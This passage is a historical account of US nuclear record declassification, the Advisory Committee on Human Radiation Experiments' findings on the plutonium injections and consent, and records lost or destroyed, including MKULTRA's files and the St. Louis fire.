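Some of the opposition came from within the department. Weeks reports that several sites resisted sharing lists of their files on radiation experiments, even with headquarters. In September 1997 the department refused a congressional request for the unedited journals of Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the two-page letter on reactor accidents in 1965 as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg had obtained clearance for the journals when he left office, but the department seized them in the 1980s and cut all or part of about a thousand sections.

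Outside the department, the newspaper columnist Frank Gaffney compared O'Leary's first press conference, held on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, to the attack itself. Former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected in 1996 to "wholesale declassifying of vital nuclear information." Schwartz replied that the Defense Department had cooperated in the releases and that nothing on his list would help anyone build, steal or sabotage a weapon. Representative Curt Weldon repeatedly accused the administration of leaking a warhead design to *U.S. News & World Report*. According to Aftergood, the picture was an artist's impression based on public sources.

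The Openness Advisory Panel, which supported the initiative, made a better argument for caution. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq found evidence of a program to enrich uranium with huge magnets. The United States had used this technique for the Hiroshima bomb and later dropped it for more efficient ones. Iraq had copied the American design of the 1940s because it suited inexperienced engineers. Old weapons secrets can therefore still be dangerous, and a beginner may find an old design more useful than a new one. This is a strong reason to protect technical designs, but it does little to justify hiding how much iodine a plant released.

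In 1998 officials discovered that other agencies had mistakenly released some nuclear weapons information while opening old files under Clinton's order. Congress responded with a law, effective that October, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*. The law required agencies to check records page by page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data before declassifying them, unless they had determined that the records were "highly unlikely" to contain any.

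The government's Information Security Oversight Office had argued against such a rule. It pointed out that over 25 years agencies had declassified more than 300 million pages of similar records, mostly without reading each page, with no evidence of harm. The National Academies' committee had judged bulk declassification too risky. The two positions are compatible, since the committee was considering the Department of Energy's own files, where nuclear secrets are much more common.

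In 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report on Chinese espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories. How much China had stolen remains in dispute. Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott linked the affair to O'Leary's initiative, although it had little to do with declassification, since spies take information that is still secret. He proposed extending the page-by-page rule to records that agencies had already declassified, and Congress agreed. Lott's amendment applied to files opened under Clinton's order, not to O'Leary's releases, which were its supposed target. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told Congress that his department had made none of the mistaken releases, according to the Department of Energy (1999).

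The Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*, the proceedings of the Harvard workshop, records a debate that November over whether the initiative had helped any country get nuclear weapons. No participant cited a case in which it had directly done so. But Troy Wade, a former weapons official who had served on the Openness Advisory Panel, said there had been "great risk" in an early "rush to declassify." Narath conceded that the balance might have shifted "a bit too far toward openness," though he thought the reaction was heavy-handed.

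The laws still hurt the initiative, because Congress provided no money for the second review and the department had to send 47 of its own declassifiers to the National Archives. Aftergood told the workshop that work on Freedom of Information Act requests for classified records had "practically ground to a halt." In 1993 O'Leary had set out to cut the average wait for a request from 18 months to three. The department completed a history of its highly enriched uranium in 2001 but released it only in 2006, after five years of requests and appeals.

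### What the second review found

The results varied greatly between batches of records. Some come from the department's reports to Congress, including its *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007). Others appear in Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, and in FAS's *some 2006 leftovers*.

| Report to Congress | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Rate |
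|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 948,000 | 14,890 | 1 in 64 |
| February 2000 | 52 million | about 40 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| November 2006 | 719,040 | 38 | 1 in 19,000 |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |

The 1999 figure is too high for a fair comparison, because it seems to count every page of any document that contained a secret. But the other rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, which suggests that the secrets were concentrated in certain files. For example, all the secrets in the 2007 report came from State Department and Army collections. This supports the Information Security Oversight Office's earlier view that reviewers should read only suspicious files page by page.

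William Burr of the National Security Archive, a private research group, calculated that the department had spent nearly $22 million by 2006 to examine 204 million pages, or about $3,300 for each page it withdrew. The real cost may have been higher. *DOE Puts Declassification Into Reverse*, Lardner's 2001 article for *The Washington Post*, put spending at $6 million to $7 million a year for the work centered at the National Archives alone.

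Lardner describes searches of files that seemed unlikely to hold nuclear secrets. Reviewers withdrew about 14 of more than 100,000 pages in President Nixon's files. Archivists said these pages held missile numbers that the United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged in 1972, many of which Henry Kissinger had announced at a news conference in a Moscow nightclub. The department also insisted on checking 18,000 boxes about the Vietnam War, including 31 boxes of applications to marry Vietnamese women. The National Archives had wanted to exempt the whole collection, but one of its senior officials conceded that he could not object to the decision, since reviewers had found some nuclear information there.

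Some of the other finds were serious. Of the 1,193 pages in the 2007 report, 339 contained Restricted Data, including the dimensions of bomb material and details of detonation systems from the 1950s and 1960s. Burr thought it understandable to retrieve such designs. The other 854 pages held Formerly Restricted Data, such as old stockpile numbers and storage sites, which he thought often had little or no sensitivity. According to Government Executive's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified* (2000), an Energy Department official argued that government documents can confirm what a foreign government only suspects, because they are more credible than other sources.

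In its 1999 report, the department said it knew of only one case in which an outsider had obtained and used information released by mistake. The information concerned where the United States had deployed nuclear weapons abroad, not how to build them. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the department might not know if a foreign agent had copied a weapon design at the National Archives.

The second search harmed people trying to review hazards more by delaying records than by removing pages. The 2007 report's list of withdrawn subjects covers weapons, uranium enrichment and naval reactors, but not accidents or radioactive releases. Steven Garfinkel, who directed the Information Security Oversight Office, told Lardner that agencies could have sped up the release of other records by certifying files as "highly unlikely" to hold nuclear secrets. None had done so by 2001, because they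 feared the department would find something they had missed.

The page-by-page rule outlasted the search that followed it and was still in force in July 2026 under the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*. That section now ties the rule to Executive Order 13526, President Obama's replacement for Clinton's order. Restricted Data still has no set date for becoming public, so an old accident report that contains even a paragraph of it stays closed until a trained reviewer has read the report.

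## How the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments worked and what it found

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments could study nuclear records that were still secret, while most outsiders had to wait for an official to read and release them. President Clinton appointed the committee on January 15, 1994, less than six weeks after Energy Secretary O'Leary confirmed the plutonium injections. According to the committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, Clinton directed every agency involved to hand over any document that might help, wherever it was and whether or not it was still secret. The 14 members, all private citizens, first met in April 1994 and published a 925-page report in October 1995.

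### Mandate and independence

The White House's *Executive Order 12891* (1994) limited the inquiry to the period from 1944 to May 30, 1974, when the federal health department issued regulations to protect human subjects. The order covered experiments that deliberately exposed people to ionizing radiation, the kind that can damage living cells, but not routine diagnosis and treatment. It also named 13 releases into the environment: Hanford's Green Run, two radiation warfare experiments at Oak Ridge, six tests of radiation weapons at Dugway in Utah, and four tests at Los Alamos that tracked radiation through the air. The committee first had to choose the standards for judging these experiments and releases.

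Ruth Faden, a professor of biomedical ethics at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee. One member represented the general public, and the others were experts in fields such as ethics, law, history, epidemiology and radiation medicine. The committee's staff included lawyers and a former newspaper reporter.

On paper, the committee's independence was imperfect. The Department of Energy paid its costs. It reported to a working group of the heads of the agencies it was investigating, including the secretaries of energy and defense and the director of central intelligence. It needed that group's consent to look further into any experiment conducted after May 1974. Some members also came from the medical specialties whose past they were judging.

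In practice, the committee seems to have had considerable freedom. Federal law required it to work largely in public, and its members wrote that their decisions about the inquiry and its findings were "entirely our own." The best evidence of this freedom is that the committee's harshest findings concerned the AEC, the predecessor of the department that funded it.

The limits on the Committee's access probably mattered more. The order required the heads of executive departments to supply information, but it did not require this of the universities and hospitals where many of the experiments took place. Some helped anyway. The University of California at San Francisco, for instance, set up its own fact-finding group, whose February 1995 report summarized the medical record of one of the plutonium patients.

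The order reserved no seat on the committee for people who had been exposed to radiation or for their families. They could testify, but they had no vote on which experiments to examine or what to conclude.

### How the committee found nearly 4,000 experiments

Nobody had a list of the experiments. The White House statement *Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments* (January 1994) announced that Christine Varney, the secretary to the cabinet, would send agencies formal instructions for retrieving and inventorying their records. Hundreds of officials then helped the committee retrieve and review hundreds of thousands of documents. Many were in collections with no obvious connection to experiments on people. Some of the most important were secret until the committee asked for them to be declassified, and other records had disappeared.

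The staff usually had to piece an experiment together from papers that different people had written decades apart. The notes to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' chapter on the injections show how this worked for Ebb Cade, whom doctors injected with plutonium at Oak Ridge. The sources include:

- an undated account of the experiment
- a letter of September 1945 enclosing Cade's medical history
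- an AEC investigator's memo from July 1974, when the agency was trying to locate him
- notes of a conversation in April 1974 with Joe Howland, a former army doctor, at a Holiday Inn in North Carolina
- the staff's own interviews, in August 1994 and January 1995, with two veterans of the wartime program.

Each document's reference number identifies its source and appears to include the date it arrived. If so, the four older papers came in four batches over seven months, three from the Department of Energy and one from the National Archives. Anyone who stopped after the first batch would have had the 1974 memo but not the account of the experiment.

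The committee identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments from 1944 to 1974, while the 1986 congressional report had described 31. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the committee searched more agencies and counted research that might have benefited patients. The number of known intentional releases also grew, from 13 to several hundred.

For the great majority of experiments, the committee found only fragmentary information, usually without the subjects' names or the doses they received. It therefore studied eight categories closely: experiments with plutonium and other bomb materials, the AEC's supply of radioisotopes (radioactive forms of elements) to researchers, research on children, whole-body irradiation, research on prisoners, experiments at bomb tests, the intentional releases, and observation of uranium miners and Marshall Islanders.

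The committee did not choose these case studies at random, although it called them representative. It chose the prisoner experiments partly because they had attracted public attention, and the research on children partly because children were more vulnerable to radiation and more likely to still be alive. The case studies are good evidence of what could happen in each category, but they cannot show what share of the 4,000 experiments was unethical.

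### Testimony and oral history

The committee held 16 public meetings, mostly in Washington, and smaller groups of members held forums in other cities. More than 200 witnesses testified. The committee's *Public Meeting* (1994) records testimony at one session from a senator and an ambassador from the Marshall Islands, where fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had contaminated inhabited islands in 1954.

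The committee included the Marshall Islanders and the uranium miners in its study partly because so many witnesses told it that their histories mattered. Neither group had been the subject of an experiment in the usual sense, because researchers had observed their exposure without controlling it.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments could do much less for individual witnesses. Many wanted to know whether radiation had made them or their relatives ill. The committee acknowledged that it had neither the resources nor the mandate to investigate all their stories, so a family could testify and still learn nothing new about its own case.

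Documents also seldom recorded what doctors had considered normal. The committee therefore interviewed eminent physicians about research in the 1940s and 1950s, in what it called the Ethics Oral History Project. The doctors were recalling events from 40 or 50 years earlier, and some had reason to remember their profession kindly, so their accounts are most convincing when they count against it. For example, the committee concluded that doctors had commonly used patients in research without telling them, and a 1946 letter about the University of California injections supports this. According to the letter, the doctors would probably inject patients without their knowledge, in line with the hospital's normal experimental method.

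### Standards for judging the past

That finding made it harder for the committee to decide whether it was fair to condemn some doctors 50 years later for not asking for consent, when many others had not asked either. The executive order was little help, because it told the committee to consider both the standards "that prevailed at the time of the experiments and that exist today."

The committee judged the experiments by three kinds of standards. The first was basic ethical principles that it considered valid in any period, such as the duties not to deceive people, expose them to harm, or use them merely as a means to someone else's ends. The second was the policies of government agencies at the time, and the third was the rules of professional ethics that doctors then widely accepted.

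A second objection was that Americans disagree about ethics today, so a public body would be imposing one group's morality on everyone. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments took this seriously but did not think it decisive, because its basic principles were broad enough for people with very different moral views to accept. People who accept the same broad principle can still disagree about how it applies. Nearly everyone agrees that deception is wrong, for example, but they may disagree about whether a vague explanation to a dying patient counts as deception.

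The committee also judged whether an act was wrong separately from how much blame a person deserved for it. An experiment could be wrong even if the doctor who ran it had some excuse. One possible excuse was ignorance that came from the surrounding culture and that the doctor could not reasonably have overcome. Another was that people had not yet worked out how a principle applied to research. The committee also would not blame an official for failing to carry out a rule that was itself immoral.

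In January 1995 the members planned to try a draft of this framework on total-body irradiation, as "a kind of test case," according to the committee's transcript. In those experiments, doctors irradiated the whole bodies of sick patients, and the government used the results to learn how radiation from nuclear weapons would affect people. The case was hard because the radiation might have helped the patients, so a doctor could sincerely believe it was treatment. The final report was most critical of research in which patients had no prospect of benefit.

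Officials had stated similar standards at the time, which weakens the objection that the experiments were judged by later ones. In April 1947 Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, wrote that experiments on patients should have some prospect of helping them, and that at least two doctors should certify in writing that the patient understood and was willing. In November he called for "informed consent in writing." The Defense Department adopted its own policy on human experiments in 1953.

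These policies do not settle who was to blame in every case, because the AEC circulated its rules to very few researchers and the Defense Department's policy was secret. Doctors who never saw a rule have a better excuse than the officials who wrote it and failed to pass it on. This helps explain why the committee blamed officials and researchers mainly for lacking policies and practices to protect people in research that could not benefit them. It blamed them less when researchers had reason to expect that the subjects would benefit.

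### The plutonium injections

Besides the 18 patients who received plutonium, researchers from the atomic bomb program injected six with uranium and five with polonium. They needed to know how fast the body gets rid of these substances, so that they could estimate a worker's exposure from the amount in his urine. None of the patients could expect any medical benefit. The evidence about the plutonium patients differed by hospital, as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found:

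| Hospital | What patients seem to have been told | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Nothing; a doctor who said he gave the injection reported that Cade had not consented | Some cancer risk, probably small; Cade seemed healthy |
| Chicago | The substance was "not necessarily for the benefit of the patients" | No cancer risk, because all seemed close to death |
| California | In one secondhand account, that it resembled substances used to control growth; some may have known nothing | Cancer risk for at least two, who lived long enough |
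| Rochester | Nothing, according to recollections and later papers | Cancer risk for those who lived; a few survived more than 20 years |

The Chicago wording sounds candid but was misleading, because "not necessarily" suggests that the injection might help. In California, one patient was a child with bone cancer who had come from Australia on a "mercy flight." He received radiation to relieve his pain and an injection unrelated to his care.

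The choice of patients at Rochester shows how research needs could increase the danger to subjects. According to a draft by one of the researchers, the team excluded people with cancer because the disease might affect metabolism in unknown ways. That made the measurements more useful for protecting healthy workers, but people without cancer were more likely to live long enough for plutonium to cause it. One Rochester patient lived until 1984. Another seems to have suffered mainly from poor nutrition, and recovered with food and rest.

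The committee found the evidence of consent weak everywhere, but it could not prove that nobody had consented. Part of its case was an inference from later events. Government scientists had hidden the purpose of their 1973 study from two survivors, and officials had told relatives of dead patients that the study concerned past medical treatment. The committee reasoned that officials were unlikely to have lied if the patients had agreed to the experiment. This inference is persuasive but not conclusive, because officials afraid of a lawsuit might have lied even if the patients had vaguely agreed.

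Elmer Allen's case is the most complicated. Two doctors attested that they had explained the experimental nature of the procedure to him and that he had consented. Seventeen of the 18 injections took place before Wilson's letters, and Allen's, in 1947, was evidently the exception. The two signatures look like an attempt to follow the April rules, but those rules also required some prospect of benefit, and there was none. The committee thought it unlikely that anyone had told Allen this, so even the best consent record in the series did not show that he knew what he was agreeing to.

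The committee judged the injections unethical, with the possible exception of polonium, for which the patients are said to have volunteered. The researchers had deceived people and used them merely as a means. The committee accepted that the work served national security and that its results still protected nuclear workers. But it said that secrecy might have justified hiding the name of a substance, but not hiding the fact that a patient was in an experiment. The researchers could also have looked for volunteers, since some people later wrote to the AEC volunteering for such research. One committee member disagreed with the committee's interpretation of the evidence.

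The committee could not conclude whether plutonium had physically harmed any of the patients. Doctors had seen slight bone changes of unclear significance in at least two survivors and in one body exhumed in 1973. Michael Yesley was a lawyer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose scientists had helped run the study. In *"Ethical Harm" and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* (Los Alamos Science, 1995), he wrote that the committee had found no evidence that the injections injured anyone. That is a little too favorable, because the committee left the question open.

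Yesley nevertheless agreed that the researchers should have asked the patients. He thought most of them, or others in their place, would have said yes to a patriotic appeal, and that people in the 1990s would then have remembered them as contributors to the nuclear program.

A later experiment is harder to excuse by the standards of its time. From 1953 to 1957, well after the AEC had written its rules, doctors in Boston injected uranium into 11 patients with terminal conditions. The doses were at least as high as one that had measurably harmed a patient at Rochester. One of the 11 had arrived unconscious after an injury, and the hospital never identified him. He could not have consented, and presumably no relative was there to consent for him.

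### Why the reports on the injections stayed secret

The AEC's reasons for keeping the plutonium research secret are unusually well documented. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been deputy medical director of the bomb program, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients. He thought the existing rules did not require officials to keep any of it secret.

Two months later, an AEC declassification officer disagreed. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes him calling the report "the most dangerous" and warning that its coldly scientific tone "would have a very poor effect on the public." Without documents to cover the legal side, he wrote, the researchers and the government could face "a devastating lawsuit." He added that the doctors had probably obtained consent, though the report mentioned none. The committee could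 not tell whether he had grounds for this or was protecting the agency against a lawsuit.

The AEC's medical division also opposed release, partly on legal grounds and partly because researchers outside the program could not get plutonium and so did not need the results. On March 31, 1947, the AEC restricted the report. That July, Argonne National Laboratory asked about the report again, saying that the directors of its biology and health divisions saw no threat to the national interest. The AEC refused because the doctors had not given the plutonium "for therapeutic reasons."

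In a 1947 memo on human experiments, the AEC made the same reasoning general policy, citing "adverse effects on public opinion" and "legal suits." The memo, together with the opinions of Friedell and the Argonne directors, makes it hard to believe that officials were simply being cautious about anything to do with plutonium, which would have been a plausible explanation without the memo.

The AEC's medical reviewers used the rules on consent to decide which secret experiments officials could declassify. Experiments that broke the rules had to stay secret. In effect, patients whom the AEC had treated worse by its own standards were less likely to find out. The rules were also secret, so the public could not object to them.

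The secrecy was less complete than the memo suggests. A report based on related research appeared in a public history of the bomb program in 1951, and Wright Langham, the Los Alamos biochemist who analyzed the patients' samples, mentioned 15 subjects at an unclassified conference in 1956. The committee's copy of the Chicago report was marked with a declassification date of December 31, 1946, with no sign that anyone had restricted it again. Specialists could therefore learn that the experiments had taken place, but the patients and their families, who had the strongest claim to know, did not read such publications.

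### Secrecy and harm

The injections were not typical of the 4,000 experiments. Most used tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that doctors follow through the body, in doses similar to those used in the 1990s. These studies are unlikely to have harmed the adults who took part, but some gave children a lifetime risk of thyroid cancer that doctors would now consider unacceptable. In several other studies, patients died soon after receiving high doses. The committee found that researchers had generally worked hard to keep risks low but had paid much less attention to consent.

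They also rarely kept their work secret. The AEC advertised its supply of radioisotopes for medical research, yet it sometimes denied sponsoring any human experiments. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments could not find a reason for those denials.

In other cases, the deception was deliberate. Researchers who wanted to measure fallout in human bones used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn babies. In 1955 Louis Hempelmann, a professor at Rochester who had worked on the plutonium study, suggested that doctors examining AEC workers claim to represent a life insurance company. He remarked that it was harder to find an excuse for examining workers than for examining former hospital patients.

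The committee found that the government had usually carried out the intentional releases to test weapons, equipment or the spread of radiation, not to study radiation's effects on people. Where scientists had estimated the doses, the releases alone were unlikely to have directly harmed members of the public. But the government had kept many of them secret for decades, and had often made no adequate record from which people could later learn what had happened to them.

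The committee's best-known judgment on secrecy is that "the physical harm from the radiation is probably less than the damage" from the secrecy and later dishonesty. The American Institute of Physics opens its account of the report, AIP (1995), with that sentence. The committee could not have measured this, since there is no common unit for cancer and distrust. The judgment fits the intentional releases well, and perhaps the tracer studies, but it cannot apply to the uranium miners. At least several hundred of them died of lung cancer after breathing radon, a radioactive gas, at levels known to be dangerous. The government studied the men while they worked, but did not require ventilation of the mines or adequately warn them. Withholding information contributed to the miners' deaths from radiation, so in their case the two kinds of damage are hard to separate.

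### Research on patients in the 1990s

The committee also examined whether similar abuses could still happen. It reviewed the documents that ethics boards at hospitals and universities had used to assess current research, both with and without radiation. It then interviewed nearly 1,900 outpatients at private hospitals and federal facilities about whether they had taken part in research and why they had agreed or refused.

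The document review found few problems in low-risk studies. Some riskier studies had excellent consent forms, but others had forms that exaggerated the likely benefits, did not explain what the research would cost patients or how it would affect their lives, or were incomprehensible to ordinary readers. Subjects of radiation research were treated no differently from subjects of other medical research, and radioisotope studies went through more review than most.

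The interviews were somewhat more encouraging. Few patients felt pressured to take part, and some had refused, which suggests that they had a real choice. But some seriously ill patients expected more benefit than the research was likely to provide. According to Yesley, many subjects did not know they were in a study, although they had signed consent forms.

The two projects could make up for some of each other's weaknesses, but not all. Documents cannot show what a doctor said at the bedside, and patients may not remember. Because the projects covered different studies and different patients, the committee could not compare a consent form with what the people who signed it had understood. It also interviewed only outpatients, so it probably missed many of the sickest people, who may find it hardest to refuse to join a study.

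A separate review of federal rules found that the government could still conduct research on people in secret, in some circumstances without their informed consent. Secret releases like those of the 1940s and 1950s also remained possible under environmental law.

### Critics of the committee

Jay Katz, a committee member and professor emeritus of law, medicine and psychiatry at Yale, argued in a separate statement that the report was not critical enough of current research. Yesley reports that Katz saw problems in three-quarters of the riskier studies the committee had reviewed, even though local ethics boards had approved their consent forms. A mass of unnecessary detail in these forms hid what the research was for and what it would mean for the patient.

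Katz's figure is alarming, though it depends on how serious a flaw must be to count. The full committee described the same research as a mixture of good and bad. Katz's concern is still hard to dismiss, because the AEC had written about consent in 1947 without securing it, and better paperwork does not correct that failure if patients sign forms they do not understand.

Egilman, Wallace and colleagues (1998) argued in *Ethical aerobics* that the committee had created "ethical loopholes" to avoid judging the researchers, had given an inconsistent history of informed consent, and had miscalculated the risks in two groups of experiments. Their main objection was that it recommended neither an apology nor compensation for the vast majority of subjects, who they said numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

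The committee's strongest defense is that the records were poor. It usually did not know who the subjects were, what dose they had received or what they had been told, so it could hardly find that a particular unnamed person had been deceived. But this defense is uncomfortable because the agencies that kept poor records of secret work benefited from the doubt they had created. The committee itself called the government's inability to account for some of its record keeping "very troubling."

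The committee's members also disagreed about how much evidence they needed before drawing an ethical conclusion. *Disagreement, Consensus, and Moral Integrity*, an article on their deliberations, describes this dispute as running through all their work, although they eventually agreed on almost every finding. According to *The Controversy over Retrospective Moral Judgment* (1996), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, they also remained divided throughout on whether to judge individuals.

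The report was clearer about what was wrong than about who was to blame. Another philosopher, Tom Beauchamp, made this criticism in *Looking Back and Judging Our Predecessors* (1996). He agreed that people can sometimes be responsible for acts committed half a century earlier, but thought the committee had not fully followed its own framework and had relatively neglected culpability. For example, it held the agencies, the responsible officials and the doctors "accountable" for the injections without working out how much blame each deserved.

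Buchanan doubted that the usual excuses would have helped the researchers much. According to Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation*, he pointed out that the committee had found no factual mistake that would excuse them. This may be too strong, since doctors had misdiagnosed some of the plutonium patients and so misjudged how long they would live. But that mistake concerned the risk of cancer and does not explain why nobody properly asked the patients for consent.

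A later National Academies report judged the government less harshly. It argued that the need for secrecy, ignorance of radiation's effects and a lack of protective technology had justified some of the government's actions and excused others. In its view, the government's responsibility grew as secrecy became less necessary and officials ignored available protections. This reasoning is reasonable for exposures that were hard to prevent, but less convincing for the injections, because asking for consent required no new technology, and for the mines, because ventilation was already possible.

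Many witnesses complained that the government had kept its secrets from the American public and not from the enemy. The committee agreed in part, but it could not give most of them an account of their own exposure. It left its complete records to the National Archives, along with a guide for citizens who wanted to keep searching. Egilman and his colleagues based much of their critique on the committee's records and transcripts.

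## Records that were destroyed, lost or never made

Declassification can open only records that still exist and can be found. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Final Report Supplemental Volume 2*, a 1995 guide to its sources, lists six possible fates for an executive agency's records: they may be at the National Archives, in a federal storage center, still at the agency, destroyed, lost or taken away. Agencies almost never kept permanent lists of what they had destroyed or lost, so the committee's staff often could not tell what had happened to a missing file.

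### The CIA's MKULTRA files

From 1953 to 1964 the CIA ran a secret program called MKULTRA, which paid for research on drugs and other ways of influencing behavior. Some subjects did not know they were taking part. One was Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, who fell to his death from a New York hotel window in 1953, about a week after unknowingly taking LSD at a meeting the CIA had called.

In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, authorized Sidney Gottlieb, the retiring head of the office responsible for MKULTRA, to destroy the program's documents, and Gottlieb destroyed all he could find. When a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated in 1975, the CIA could offer little more than two old reports by inspectors and some payment records. Almost everyone who had worked on the parts of the program that interested the senators had left the agency.

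John Marks, a former State Department official who wrote about intelligence, then filed a FOIA request. According to the CIA's *Documents Referring To Discovery Of Additional MKULTRA Material* (1977), earlier searches had covered only the branches most likely to have produced or seen such papers. The employee who handled FOIA requests on the subject checked the lists of everything the office had sent to storage, including its budget section's files, and found seven boxes. The budget section had stored them in 1970. Such papers normally stayed with the project's own files, and nobody knew why these had not. Turner told the Senate in *Statement of Admiral Stansfield Turner Director of Central Intelligence* (1977) that the agency had overlooked the boxes when it tried to destroy them in 1973 and again when it searched for them in 1975.

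The same employee reasoned that the CIA would have handled the money for MKSEARCH, MKULTRA's successor, in much the same way. On August 15, 1977, he found the MKSEARCH financial folders too, according to the CIA's *Statement of Director of Central Intelligence* (1977).

The seven boxes were good evidence of where the money went. They covered 149 subprojects and named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including universities, hospitals and three prisons. They also showed that the CIA had given $375,000 to a medical institution's building fund through an intermediary. The gift looked private, so the government matched it with public money, and the institution never learned who the donor was.

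The boxes contained much weaker evidence of what researchers had done to people. Of 56 subprojects on behavioral drugs, six involved tests on people who did not know about them, and 14 definitely used volunteers. Another 19 probably used volunteers but may have included unwitting subjects, and 17 probably involved no human tests. The number of subprojects with unwitting subjects could therefore be from six to 25. The boxes contained no names of people drugged without their knowledge, so the CIA could not simply write to them. Turner said his staff were looking for clues to their identities.

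CIA officials differed over how informative the find was. David Brandwein, then head of Gottlieb's old office, wrote in June 1977 that most of the folders gave "a reasonably complete picture of the avenues of research." Turner told the Senate in August that most of the material revealed little about the activities themselves. Both could be right, because the boxes held research proposals but generally lacked progress reports showing what the researchers did.

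In 1963 the CIA's inspector general noted that the program's practice was to keep no records of how it planned and approved tests. Even if Gottlieb had not destroyed the files, investigators might never have learned who approved a particular test, or why.

Destroying the files also made it harder for the CIA to clear itself. MKULTRA was authorized to experiment with radiation, and in 1995 the agency concluded that the program had probably never done so. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found no evidence to the contrary, but it had limited ability to examine CIA files directly. Michael Warner, a CIA historian, wrote that suspicions "will not fade any time soon" because the files were destroyed and the CIA had been in contact with experimenters at other agencies.

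### Routine disposal and the St. Louis fire

The committee assumed, probably rightly, that in the great majority of cases agencies had lost or destroyed records in the normal course of business. Each agency has schedules that set how long staff must keep each type of record before they may destroy it. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, had sent some of its files to a federal storage center in New Jersey. The Department of Energy reported that staff following the schedules had destroyed all the relevant files there dating from 1950 to 1975, though many other records survived at the laboratory.

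Such schedules make sense for most paperwork, since no agency can keep everything. They work badly for radiation records because the harm can take so long to appear. If an agency kept a file for ten years, for example, it might destroy the file before an exposed worker developed cancer and had a reason to ask for it.

Nearly all the files of the AEC's Division of Intelligence were lost in three rounds of destruction. The Advisory Committee thought they had probably included information on intentional releases. After the AEC abolished the division in 1971, staff began destroying its older papers and continued until at least May 1974. A second purge began after the Department of Energy took over in 1977, reportedly because storage space was short. In 1988, the department required its offices to inventory every document classified as Secret. Many offices destroyed such documents to avoid the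 work, and the last of the division's files may have been among them. Staff had kept lists of what they destroyed, but later routinely destroyed the lists too.

Accidents also destroyed records. A fire that broke out on July 12, 1973, at the National Personnel Records Center near St. Louis destroyed between 16 and 18 million files on former members of the armed forces. The losses included about 80 percent of the files on Army personnel discharged between 1912 and 1960, and about 75 percent of those on Air Force personnel discharged between 1947 and 1964 whose surnames came after Hubbard in the alphabet. The center had no copies of the files and no index of them.

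Many of the soldiers who had taken part in nuclear tests left the Army during those years. Archivists have since reconstructed many veterans' service from other sources, including pay vouchers. Like the CIA's budget folders, the vouchers survived because a different office kept them. They can show when a soldier served, but not necessarily whether he was near a nuclear explosion.

### Measurements nobody took

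Some records can't be recovered because nobody took the measurements. The uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, processed material recycled from reactors, which contained traces of plutonium and neptunium, another long-lived radioactive metal. In a surviving 1960 memo, an AEC official wrote that possibly 300 people there should be checked for neptunium, but that the plant was reluctant to go ahead because the union might use the results to demand hazard pay.

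Nobody measured radioactive iodine in the thyroids of farmers' children near Hanford in the years when the plant released the most of it, although a biologist had secretly held an instrument over the thyroids of local livestock in 1946. Iodine-131 decays so quickly that less than a thousandth is left after 80 days, so by 1986, when residents learned of the releases, no test could detect what they had absorbed in the 1940s. By contrast, plutonium stays in the body for decades, which is why scientists could still study some of the patients who had been injected with it in 1973.

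A missing measurement can also be hard to recognize. If a worker's file lists no radiation dose, he may have received none, or nobody may have measured it. Scientists who estimate past doses have to decide which is more likely.

### Files that nobody could find

Some records probably existed in 1994 but were inaccessible. From 1949 to 1979, an office at the Smithsonian Institution collected summaries of research, including work that federal agencies sponsored. The Advisory Committee needed this kind of central list, and the summaries survived on microfiche. But the index was on magnetic tape in a 1970s computer format that the Smithsonian's technicians could not read, so the committee's staff did not review the collection.

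At Oak Ridge, officials had spent years moving classified papers from other files into one collection of about 300 cubic feet, which was not arranged by date, subject or origin. Its electronic index was also classified. The AEC's Insurance Branch had helped decide whether reports on human experiments should stay secret. When the committee's staff visited in November 1994, they found a few critical papers from the branch in the collection, but no others from that office.

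The staff also learned to be careful about concluding that a record had never existed. They believed that nobody had taken word-for-word minutes at meetings of the AEC's advisory committee on biology and medicine, until they found such minutes for a few meetings in a collection about fallout. They do not seem to have established whether anyone took them at the other meetings.

Secrecy could hide even the rules for keeping records. *The Records of Our Past*, part of the final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes fragments showing that the Department of Veterans Affairs had kept "confidential" files in case people made claims over radiation injuries. The Energy and Defense Departments had evidently taken part. None of the three departments could determine what was in the files or who had access to them.

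The Defense Department started its own review on January 7, 1994, eight days before President Clinton created the committee. Its officials initially identified about 2,600 projects and studies, according to the department's *Results of DoD Human Radiation Experiments Records Search*. They often had trouble distinguishing experiments from medical treatment, so they included doubtful cases. This was sensible for a search, but it means that 2,600 is not a count of experiments. Ordinary treatment may inflate the figure and missing records may lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

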